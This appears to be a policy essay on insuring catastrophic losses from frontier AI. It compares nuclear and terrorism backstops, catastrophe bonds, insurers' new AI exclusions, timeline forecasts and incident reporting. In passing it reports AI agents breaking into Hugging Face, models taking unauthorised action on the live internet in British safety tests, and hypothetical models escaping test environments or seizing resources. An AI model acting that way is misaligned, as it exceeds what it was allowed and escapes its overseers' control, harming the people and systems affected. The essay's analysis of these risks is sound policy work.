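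Economists have long distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Betting on a fair die involves risk, but someone betting on a die that might be loaded faces uncertainty and will want better terms. Gallagher Re, a broker, says that uncertainty "almost always leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both". Its representative, Pocock, goes further in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced."

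This complaint is fair, but Mythos is an imperfect example. Global Reinsurance points out that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its findings. Testing can also cost much less than a catastrophe premium. Risk & Insurance reports that one broad set of tests on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost just under $5,000, though a serious search for dangerous abilities would cost far more.

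Better access would narrow the range of prices but would not turn uncertainty into risk, because testing a model can't show how many criminal groups will try to misuse it. In the example of the four estimates, the underwriter could learn from testing how often capable attackers get past the safeguards. If she knew that number exactly and her other three estimates stayed the same, her range for expected claims would shrink from $2.2 million–$180 million to about $3 million–$134 million. If she could also measure how much the model helps an attacker, the range would shrink to about $4 million–$95 million.

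### Whether a wrong price is better than none

Any premium for insurance against an AI catastrophe will probably be wrong, perhaps by a factor of ten. Trout thinks even a crude premium would help, because an overconfident founder would have to pay something now.

Whether an inaccurate price is better than none in practice depends on whether it is too high or too low. Suppose the true expected cost is $20 million a year, and a safeguard that costs $5 million a year would halve it. The safeguard would reduce the expected cost by $10 million a year, so the developer ought to buy it. But if the insurer charges only $2 million a year and halves the premium for developers that have the safeguard, the developer would save $1 million on its premium, which is too little to make it buy the safeguard.

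If the insurer charges $200 million, the developer saves $100 million and buys the safeguard. It might also buy a second safeguard that costs $50 million and prevents only $5 million of harm. A company with revenue of tens of billions of dollars could afford that waste, but it might force a small developer to close.

In both cases the premium has to fall when the developer becomes safer. An insurer may be able to set premiums this way without knowing the true probability of a disaster. Judging which of two developers guards its models better is easier than estimating whether either will cause a disaster once in 100 years or once in 1,000. But the general level of the premium still matters, because it determines how much a developer saves by improving.

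Badly underpriced insurance can be worse than none. The developer takes less care because it is covered, and the insurer collects too little to pay for proper inspections. Trout warns that insurers entering a new market sometimes undercharge to win customers and gather claims data. They soon discover the mistake when losses are small, but they could underprice catastrophe cover for 20 years and find out only when they had to pay $2 billion on one policy.

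It therefore seems better to set premiums too high at first than too low, especially if the insurer is a mutual, which can return any surplus to its members. A mutual that charged too little would have to ask them for more money after a disaster, when they might not have it.

Insurers may also already cover some AI losses without charging for them, through policies that neither mention nor exclude AI ("silent cover"). In those cases, the alternative to a wrong price is free cover rather than no cover. Ordinary policies covered terrorism this way before 2001. Trout reports that terrorism underwriters now have models, which they consider very uncertain but better than nothing.

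## Who could pay for losses beyond private capacity

An insurer that priced a catastrophe correctly would still need enough money to pay for it. The best-known figure for a frontier developer is OpenAI's cover of up to $300 million. People familiar with the policy gave the Financial Times that figure in October 2025, but another source disputed it. CSIS puts the highest publicly visible cover for any frontier developer in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

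Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion of its own money to settle a copyright lawsuit over books, and is reportedly considering using investors' funds for future settlements. The company could afford the $1.5 billion, which is about eight days of sales at its current annualized revenue of $65 billion. But a pandemic or a blackout could cause much larger losses.

Insurers could afford to offer more coverage than they do now. They already sell airlines and nuclear operators policies in the low billions of dollars. A $20 billion loss would use up less than 2 percent of American property and casualty insurers' $1.1 trillion surplus, and a $100 billion loss about 9 percent. These percentages understate the difficulty, because the same money has to cover hurricanes, wildfires and car crashes, and each insurer decides for itself how much to risk on AI. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says the industry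 doesn't yet have enough capacity for the companies that supply AI models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up captives, but these would add no outside money unless they bought reinsurance.

Silent cover might also pay for part of a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues estimate that it makes up over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents. They took the figure from a fact sheet by Aon, and three Aon employees co-wrote their report. We can't work out from that percentage how much money victims could expect.

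Victims couldn't rely on this money anyway. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to add AI exclusions to their policies, and CSIS reports that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because someone suing it alleged that it used AI. Trout and colleagues themselves advise insurers to start excluding AI catastrophes that their policies now cover without mentioning them, so that everyone can see these losses are uninsured.

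### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a nuclear loss

In 1957, the United States adopted a plan to pay for nuclear accidents. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress has extended to 2065, divides the cost of harm to the public into layers.

The first layer is about $500 million of liability insurance that the operator buys for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the maximum contribution to about $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5 percent for legal costs. With about 95 reactors, that comes to roughly $15 billion. Trout and colleagues give about $13 billion, which appears to be the total before the increase.

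The law caps the industry's liability at the sum of these two layers, about $15.5 billion. Above the cap, Congress has promised to do whatever it decides is necessary to compensate victims, which could include charging the industry more. Congress hasn't set aside any money for this third layer or said who would pay, though Trout and colleagues describe it as the government's.

The second layer would also pay out slowly. An operator owes at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so the industry would contribute about $2.4 billion in the first year and take almost seven years to pay the full amount. Someone would have to lend victims the rest in the meantime. No American accident has been expensive enough to reach the second layer, so it is untested.

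### How the terrorism schemes differ

The Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear companies pay for the risk they create. This wouldn't work for terrorism, because terrorists can't be made to insure against the harm they cause, so governments have helped the victims' insurers instead.

The American scheme came after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. Much of the rest came from public fear, and the withdrawal of terrorism insurance probably added to the losses. Major construction projects stopped because banks required borrowers to carry cover that they could no longer buy.

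Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers have to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares the largest losses. Under the law as renewed in 2019, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums from the relevant kinds of policy, and the government then pays 80 percent of the remaining claims. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

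An insurer with $500 million of such premiums and $1 billion of claims would pay the first $100 million. The government would pay 80 percent of the other $900 million, or $720 million, so the insurer would pay $280 million in all. If total losses were below a threshold set by law, the Treasury would have to recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance, so businesses far from an attack could help pay for it.

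Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional Irish Republican Army drove reinsurers out of the market for terrorism cover. Pool Re is a mutual that reinsures its member insurers, which pay premiums in advance and bear the first part of any loss. If an attack exhausts Pool Re's funds, the Treasury provides the rest, and Pool Re repays it from later premiums. The Treasury must certify that the attack was terrorism. In 2018 Pool Re began covering physical damage from cyberterrorism.

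Trout and colleagues call the American scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's guarantee, whereas Pool Re pays the British Treasury for one. Carpenter and his co-authors defend the scheme, citing a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that it had strengthened the private market. Both claims could be true, because a subsidy can help a market grow and also make its customers less careful.

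Price-Anderson also subsidizes operators, because the cap means they don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Trout and colleagues point out that the scheme has made a modest profit for the government, but any government guarantee that charges a fee will make money until there is a disaster.

Neither terrorism scheme would pay for an AI accident that involved no terrorists, such as an escaped model that damaged a power grid.

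### A $15 billion AI loss

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI, which would pay losses above what private companies can carry. Its preferred model is the Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents. CSIS says that Trout and colleagues sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but this seems to be a misreading. In their text, $500 million is the first layer of the nuclear scheme, and the low tens of billions is the size of catastrophe that private markets could bear. They include a diagram of layers for AI, but mark its proportions as illustrative. CSIS says the exact figures matter less than having the industry pay before the government does.

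To illustrate with these figures, suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down hospitals and payment systems across several countries, and courts find the developer liable for $15 billion. The developer's own insurance pays the first $500 million. An industry pool with a limit of $20 billion pays the other $14.5 billion, which five developers split equally at $2.9 billion each, and the government pays nothing. If the pool's limit were $10 billion instead, each developer would pay $2 billion and the government would pay the remaining $4.5 billion.

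A scheme like the American one for terrorism would divide the same loss very differently. If the victims were fully insured and their insurers collected $20 billion a year in the relevant premiums, the insurers would pay a deductible of $4 billion and a fifth of the remaining $11 billion.

| Design | Insurers pay | Developers pay | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with a $20 billion pool | $0.5 billion | $14.5 billion | Nothing |
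| Layers with a $10 billion pool | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Terrorism-style sharing | $6.2 billion | Nothing, unless the insurers sue | $8.8 billion, some of which it may recover from policyholders |

The layered design is better for prevention because each developer would have billions at stake in the others' safety. If losses were shared as they are in terrorism insurance, hospitals and shops could pay higher premiums because of a developer's mistake.

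Equal shares would be unfair to smaller developers. A $2.9 billion share would be about 4.5 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but almost three years' revenue for a developer that brings in $1 billion a year. Price-Anderson charges by the reactor, so a utility with ten reactors owes ten times as much as one with a single reactor. An AI pool could charge each developer by its revenue or the computing power it uses.

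A more serious problem is that the developers would pay only after the disaster. People don't stop buying electricity because a reactor fails in another state, but an AI catastrophe could scare customers and investors away from every developer at once, when each owed $2.9 billion. Governments might also order some models offline. The pool could require its members to deposit the money in advance. Anthropic could probably afford that, but a small company could not.

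### Shared residual liability

Splitting the loss equally also makes the developer that causes it less careful. In the example, that developer causes $15 billion of damage and pays $2.9 billion of it, the same as each of its rivals.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Benjamin Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes that the responsible developer pay first and the rest of the industry pay only what it cannot, according to Trout and colleagues' summary. If that developer could pay $10 billion on top of its insurance, its four rivals would owe the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $1.1 billion each. The responsible developer would pay more than three times as much as in an equal split, so it would have a much stronger reason to prevent the accident.

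A developer's rivals would still have a reason to watch it. Trout and colleagues think the rule would encourage the industry to police itself, because developers, who already share a reputation, would also share the debt. They would have the strongest incentive to watch reckless start-ups with no savings, which most need watching, because those would leave their rivals the largest bill.

But Google can't make a start-up delay a launch just because Google might have to pay for the consequences. The rule would also need to let developers inspect one another, as nuclear operators do, and stop a dangerous developer. Otherwise, the richest developers would in effect provide free insurance for the poorest. They might respond by buying small rivals or lobbying to keep them out of the industry, which wouldn't necessarily make AI safer.

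The proposal also would not save the responsible developer from bankruptcy. That is good for deterrence, but if the developer collapsed, businesses that depend on its models could suffer further losses.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money before any disaster happens. A separate company holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors interest every year. If the disaster described in the bond happens, some or all of the money is used to pay claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Insurers and reinsurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

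AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Gabriel Weil co-wrote, proposes catastrophe bonds for frontier AI. It roughly estimates that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want a yearly return of 10 to 14 percent to take on such an unfamiliar risk. At those rates, five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million.

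That would pay for about 2 to 3 percent of a $15 billion loss. According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would pay for 20 to 33 percent. This growth is speculative, and Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. The bonds are expensive because the money has to sit in a trust, but this also means victims don't have to rely on a developer that may have gone bankrupt.

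The bond has to specify what triggers the payment. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* considers three possibilities:

- A court awards damages against the developer. This is accurate, but victims could wait years for the money.
- Something measurable happens, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. This is fast, but the event might do no harm, or harm might come about in a way that nobody thought to measure.
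- AI losses across the whole industry pass a certain total. Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could end up paying for a careless rival's accident.

The article suggests combining the first two, so that a technical failure would freeze the money and a court ruling would release it. This would stop the money from disappearing during the lawsuit, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

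The likely buyers of AI catastrophe bonds are hedge funds and funds that specialise in insurance risks. They like hurricane bonds because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market much. An AI catastrophe would probably send AI shares down, so investors who owned both the bonds and the shares would lose money on both. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but they would probably ask for more interest to cover the cost.

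Supporters also hope that the bond's price would show how likely investors think a catastrophe is. As with insurance premiums, though, it is hard to tell how much of the price compensates for uncertainty. If a bond pays 12 percent, investors might see a 2 percent chance of losing everything, or they might see a 1 percent chance and want more compensation for uncertainty. Comparing the prices of different developers' bonds would be more informative. If one developer's bonds fell sharply after a break-in and its rivals' bonds didn't, it would probably mean investors thought that developer had become more dangerous.

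According to the article, if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they think the developer knows something they don't, and fear losing money as a result. Trout and colleagues make a similar objection, and add that someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk before selling the bond.

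*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety based on outside audits. Safer developers would pay less interest, which could give developers an incentive to improve safety. But the people compiling the index would need the access to models that insurers lack.

### Deciding when the money is due

Even a well-funded backstop can fail if people disagree about whether it covers the disaster. In 2017 the NotPetya attack disabled computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. Many hospitals could not survive the six years of litigation that Merck went through.

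CSIS concludes that a law creating an AI backstop should say in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be, and which official decides. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. If a foreign intelligence agency used an American model to help write software that blacked out several cities, the event could be classed as an AI catastrophe, an act of terrorism or an act of war, and each possible payer would have reason to choose the description that made someone else pay. CSIS suggests defining a category of "foundation model failure", but that might not cover this case, because the model may have worked as its user wanted.

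It might be better to base the trigger for a backstop on the harm and the model's part in it. The backstop could apply when losses exceed $10 billion and an official finds that a frontier model contributed substantially, whether or not anyone meant to cause harm. The official would need the developer's logs to judge the model's contribution, so the law would have to require developers to keep them.

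CSIS's other concern is that AI losses may be scattered. Nuclear reactors are at known sites, one federal agency supervises them, and an accident starts at a single plant. A faulty AI model could cause 30,000 businesses to lose $500,000 each. That also adds up to $15 billion, but the claims would go to many insurers under many kinds of policy, and some businesses might never realise that the model was to blame. Someone would have to collect the claims and establish that they shared a cause before anyone could tell that losses had passed the threshold.

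This is a strong objection to copying the nuclear scheme for faults in widely used business software, but a weaker one for the catastrophes that worry people most. A nuclear accident can also harm hundreds of thousands of people across several states, but the law makes their claims easier to handle by directing them to the plant's operator, which lawyers call exclusive liability. A law could likewise direct claims for specified AI catastrophes to the developer, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

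Trout and colleagues note that the developer could still recover money from others who were at fault. This matters because many companies can affect the risk. If a utility connected an AI agent to its control room without safeguards, the developer should be able to make it pay a share, because otherwise the utility would have little reason to be careful.

### What a government promise does to safety

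A government backstop could encourage developers to take more risks, since taxpayers would pay for the worst disasters, but this incentive may already exist. Trout and colleagues argue that a government can't credibly refuse to help after a large enough disaster, and that everyone knows this. If they are right, developers already benefit from an implicit guarantee and pay nothing for it. A formal backstop would let the government charge for the guarantee and attach conditions, such as security requirements. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private evaluator could produce.

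This is a good argument for a backstop that charges a fee and pays only after the industry has lost a lot of money, but not for a free one, which would make the existing promise more certain without getting anything in return.

CSIS wants Congress to draft the backstop law now but wait for better loss data before putting it into effect. It says that if private insurers can manage on their own, the backstop would never pay out and so "would cost nothing". That isn't quite right, because the promise of a backstop can make people less careful even if nobody ever collects on it.

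Waiting for data may not help much either. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, but neither records of small failures nor claims data would help much in estimating the cost of a catastrophe.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a better approach for that purpose, an exercise for AI similar to one the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers to estimate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, when participation became compulsory for all but the smallest. Losses exceeded $240 billion in one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to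 $7 million a year to run.

The exercise would show Congress how much it might have to pay, but not how likely that was. A promise to pay $50 billion is worth $50 million a year if the annual chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, and $500 million a year if it is 1 in 100. Five developers splitting the fee equally would each pay $10 million a year in the first case and $100 million in the second. Congress would have to set the fee without knowing which probability was closer to the truth, much as a private insurer would.

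## How quickly cover could arrive

A backstop or a $2 billion policy helps only if someone sets it up before the disaster. Insurers and governments have taken between one and about twenty years to create cover for new dangers. Forecasts for AI that could do most research or office work by itself range from about 2028 to 2050. Insurance could arrive decades before such AI or many years after it, depending partly on who sets up the cover.

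### How long earlier markets took

The table counts from the time businesses first needed the cover to the time they could readily buy it.

| Cover | Need appeared | Usable cover | Wait | Did a disaster come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Late 1990s | Late 2010s | About 20 years | Not one disaster, but several large thefts of data |
| Nuclear liability, United States | 1954 | 1957 | 3 years | No |
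| Terrorism, Britain | April 1992 | 1993 | About a year | Yes |
| Terrorism, United States | September 2001 | November 2002 | 14 months | Yes |

CSIS gives similar dates for cyber and terrorism cover. Trout dates the first licences for commercial reactors to 1946, which would make the wait for nuclear cover eleven years. The wait was arguably shorter, because the 1946 law kept reactors in government hands and companies could own them only after Congress changed the law in 1954.

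Cyber insurance shows how long a market can take to develop when nobody is forced to buy or sell. The first policies offered narrow protection and very low limits because underwriters had almost no losses to study. They had more to study after hackers broke into Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017. By the late 2010s, American companies were paying several billion dollars a year for standalone cyber policies.

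Those policies still often exclude some of the worst attacks. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the London law firm Stewarts, notes that insurers widely exclude state-sponsored attacks, following bulletins from Lloyd's in 2022 and 2024. If AI insurance followed the same course, after 20 years businesses would have good cover for ordinary mistakes but might still have none for an attack by a foreign intelligence agency.

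The terrorism schemes were much faster because they restored cover that had once existed. American insurers had covered terrorism before 2001, so they had the customers and contracts and knew what each building was worth. After the attacks they lacked only the willingness to bear the largest losses, and the government took over most of those. Nobody can restore catastrophe cover for frontier AI in this way, because no insurer is known to have sold a developer $2 billion of it.

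Nuclear liability is a closer precedent, since the cover was new and Congress acted before the first large commercial American reactor started up. But utilities refused to build reactors without insurance, and the government wanted reactors, so both had a reason to hurry. Frontier AI developers have gone ahead without catastrophe cover. Unless a law stops them, they can continue as long as investors and customers accept it.

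The fast precedents are also better evidence about paying victims than about preventing harm, because a government can promise money much faster than insurers can learn what makes a customer dangerous. Nuclear operators had liability cover from 1957, but the mutual that ties their premiums to the industry's own inspections was formed only after the Three Mile Island accident 22 years later. American businesses could buy terrorism cover again 14 months after the September 2001 attacks, yet Trout reports that underwriters remain very unsure of their models of terrorism.

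### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

A few specialists have started selling AI cover, but most large insurers have been preparing to remove it from their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, published standard exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. Insurers began filing them with state regulators a month later, and the three versions for general liability policies took effect in January 2026.

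The broad exclusion removes cover for all injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", such as libel, and a third removes cover for injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. The broad and products exclusions matter most for catastrophes because they remove cover for deaths and physical destruction.

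The AI exclusion forms spread quickly. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count by Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. The company found none in mid-2025 and 4,078 state-level records of them by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There are far fewer insurers than records, since an insurer that files in 49 states produces at least 49 records. CSIS puts the number of insurance groups that have applied at more than 60, which is a better guide to how many insurers are involved.

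Insurers also don't necessarily use the exclusions they are allowed to use, so the best evidence of their use is in the contracts insurers renew. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* quotes an AIG spokesman as saying the insurer adopts the standard forms automatically, but CSIS reports that AIG had no plans to apply them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

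Some insurers have also written AI exclusions for policies other than general liability. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is for policies that protect directors, professionals and pension trustees. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* adds that Hamilton Select has an exclusion for professional liability and that Philadelphia Insurance has drafted one for technology companies. Cyber policies have changed less. In December 2026, Stewarts wrote that insurers had not yet widely adopted exclusions that would bar a claim by a victim in Hugging Face's position.

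Insurers may exclude AI agents next. CSIS reports that Verisk confirmed on July 10 that it was drafting exclusions for agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In October, a Verisk spokeswoman said the company was still considering the exclusions.

Buyers have begun to push back. That month Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted. Marsh negotiates for the buyers of insurance, so it prefers broad policies, but its chief executive, John Doyle, also said there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Insurers are excluding AI mostly because they fear future losses, and with so few claims they have little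 to base a price on.

### Retreat or first step

CSIS sees these exclusions as a retreat. It argues that insurers have usually disciplined a new technology by setting conditions for cover, but that most are now only securing the right to refuse it. It says that for many businesses, an activity nobody will insure is effectively prohibited. Frontier developers are an exception, since they have grown very large with little cover.

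On the other reading, insurers exclude a new risk from old policies so they can sell cover for it separately. Suppose a factory pays $100,000 a year for general liability insurance that also covers its AI systems. It has no reason to pay another $20,000 for an AI policy. If the insurer excludes AI from the first policy, the factory may buy the second, and the insurer can then set a separate limit and ask how the factory uses AI. Lam adds that an underwriter who can't exclude a risk might refuse the customer altogether.

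Cyber insurance is the usual example of this sequence, but it doesn't fit very well. Small cyber policies existed by the late 1990s, and the standard exclusions came in the 2000s and 2010s, so a business that lost cyber cover under its general policy could generally buy a separate policy. Trades Coverage found no equivalent for AI among admitted insurers, whose policies state regulators approve. A contractor that loses its AI cover would have to go to the specialist market.

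But that market is growing. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Cowbell's policy follows in January 2027. For routine losses, the exclusions look like the first step towards a separate product, although some businesses will probably go without cover in the meantime.

There is little sign of a second step for catastrophes. Hindustan Times quotes George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, as saying that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The new products are also a poor fit for frontier models. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. A general-purpose model has no single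 declared purpose, and Anthropic tells investors that developers can't fully control any given output.

Several lawyers expect AI insurance to develop faster than cyber insurance did. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the American law firm Fenwick, predicts a similar path on "a more compressed timeline". AI exclusions spread across the country in about a year, but this is weak evidence of how soon cover will follow. An insurer needs only a lawyer and a regulator's approval to exclude a risk, while to sell a $2 billion policy it also needs capital and someone who can judge the danger.

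### When dangerous AI could arrive

Forecasts for AI differ partly because people are forecasting different things. Some of the earliest dates are based on the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, says that if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks.

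*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates a similar rate of progress, with the length of task that AI models can complete doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, tested in March, at 16 hours or more. A month's work is about 160 hours, ten times as long, so at the project's rate models would be able to complete month-long tasks between April and June 2027.

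That calculation could easily be wrong. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its headline measure only requires the model to succeed half the time. A company wouldn't hand over a month of research to a system that failed that often, unless checking the results took little work.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it already has a "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The date is a target, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to sound optimistic. But it controls the work and knows things about its unreleased models that other forecasters don't.

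In the list of AGI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about 1,800 forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 (as of July 2026). This means one system that passes several tests, including a conversation in which it has to seem human. About 1,900 expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032, but that question also requires the system to assemble a model car, a skill that a terrorist misusing AI wouldn't need it to have.

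The latest date comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026). Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it comes before 2100, and the median for its best general forecasters was 2047. The definition is very demanding, since the AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has since said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, 2026).

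None of these is a forecast of when the first catastrophe might happen. An AI could help someone make a pathogen while still being bad at tax law, so the danger could come long before 2050 even if the experts are right. Cyberattacks may already have become more dangerous. CSIS cites Gallagher Re's finding that attackers began exploiting newly disclosed software flaws within about 10 hours in 2026, down from more than two years in 2018. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 British government safety tests. None of the summer's break-ins did substantial harm, but a developer whose model did $2 billion of damage tomorrow would have far too little cover.

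### Comparing the dates

We compare three dates for AI with three for insurance. The AI dates are OpenAI's target of March 2028, Metaculus's forecast of October 2032, and the expert median, for which we use January 2050.

The first insurers to specialise in AI liability began selling policies in 2025. If governments leave insurance to the market and it takes 20 years to develop, as cyber insurance did, catastrophe cover would arrive around January 2045. This estimate is optimistic in one respect, because cyber insurance still doesn't fully cover the worst attacks.

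If Congress passes a mandate by January 2028 and a mutual takes three years to open, as nuclear cover did, cover would begin by January 2031. Congress may well not act that soon, because President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and none of the bills described earlier requires developers to carry insurance.

Suppose a disaster happens a year after the AI arrives, and the government responds by creating cover 14 months later, as it did after September 2001.

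| AI arrives | Left to the market (January 2045) | Mandated (January 2031) | Built after a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | Gap of 17 years | Gap of almost 3 years | Gap of about 2 years, including the disaster |
| October 2032 | Gap of 12 years | No gap; cover is almost 2 years early | Gap of about 2 years, including the disaster |
| January 2050 | No gap; cover is 5 years early | No gap; cover is 19 years early | Gap of about 2 years, including the disaster |

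A scheme set up in response to a disaster would pay only for the next one, so waiting for a disaster is worse than it looks, even though it seems to leave the shortest gap if AI arrives in 2028. The outcome might be better if a weaker AI caused a smaller accident first, because that would do less harm and start the 14 months sooner. But insurers can ignore a warning, as American insurers did after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

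A mandate would make the most difference if AI arrived in October 2032, the middle date, because it would close a 12-year gap. If AI arrived in 2050, the market would be ready without a mandate. If it arrived in March 2028, a mandate would come too late unless everything moved much faster. Congress would have to pass the law by June 2027 even if the developers could open a mutual in nine months, which is how long the nuclear utilities took to found their inspection institute. Unlike the institute, a mutual would also need enough money to pay claims.

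The 2045 date is the weakest of the assumptions. Trout and his colleagues hope for cover in the billions by 2030, which would be 15 years earlier. OpenAI's roughly $300 million of cover would have to double about every 13 months from now to reach $2 billion by January 2030. That is fast for insurance, but not absurd given how quickly the AI companies are growing. Cover arriving then would leave a gap of almost two years if AI arrived in March 2028, and no gap if it arrived on either of the later dates.

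The gaps are also based on the assumption that cover is useful as soon as someone sells it. An insurer that opened in January 2031 would still have to hire specialists, examine the models and persuade developers to improve their safeguards. It could speed this up by employing evaluators who already work inside the companies, but if inspections took the first year, the improvements might not come until 2032.

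### Learning from incidents

CSIS thinks government could help this insurance market develop years, perhaps decades, sooner, mostly by giving insurers better information. It recommends starting with a national database of AI incidents, modelled on one for aviation.

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake, but the crew that crashed hadn't been warned about it. NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year about mistakes that others might not have noticed. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and people who report get some protection from punishment.

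CSIS proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, do the same for AI. This wouldn't need a new law, so the agency could probably open a database within one to two years, about as long as the aviation system took. Insurers would then have to wait for reports. With 100 incidents of one kind and a reliable count of the systems in use, they could estimate how often that kind happens to within about 20 percent. If companies reported 50 unauthorised payments by AI agents each year, reaching 100 would take two years, so the data might be useful for pricing ordinary policies by about 2030.

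Catastrophes are too rare for insurers to learn much from counting losses. If a $2 billion disaster happened once a century, insurers would need 10,000 years to record 100 of them. They could learn more from near misses. Fifty reports of AI agents escaping from test environments could show which barriers fail most often, and an insurer could require better barriers without knowing the chance of a disaster.

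Incident reports are harder to keep anonymous in frontier AI than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only about five leading developers. If a report described an unreleased model that escaped during a large training run, people in the industry could probably guess whose it was. CSIS also argues that AI incidents are mostly safe to publish, since attackers can't use a report of an invented medical code. That is true of most business errors, but a report that explained how someone got past a model's safeguards against helping people make weapons would need much tighter control.

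### Making developers report

Companies are least likely to voluntarily report the incidents that could cost them the most, so CSIS proposes requiring them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the federal draft of June 2026 also includes reporting requirements.

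A state can require incident reports quickly. California's 2025 law, which makes large AI developers report serious incidents, took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Congress is likely to be slower. It passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and the agency in charge still hadn't finished the detailed rules by the end of 2025. An AI law passed in 2027 could easily take until 2030 or later to produce its first reports.

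The reports would also have to reach insurers. When a developer reports an escaped model to Illinois, its insurer doesn't automatically find out, and the state may have good reasons to keep the details private. Insurers could require the same 72-hour report as a condition of cover, but they would then receive reports only from developers that buy it.

CSIS wants a federal law to keep the reports out of lawsuits, so that companies will be more candid. This could make insurance easier to price, but it could also make developers harder to sue. If a hospital suing a developer couldn't use the developer's report of a known weakness, the developer would have less reason to fix that weakness. A reasonable compromise would protect the report itself but still allow the underlying emails, logs and test results to be used in court.

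### Making insurers say what they cover

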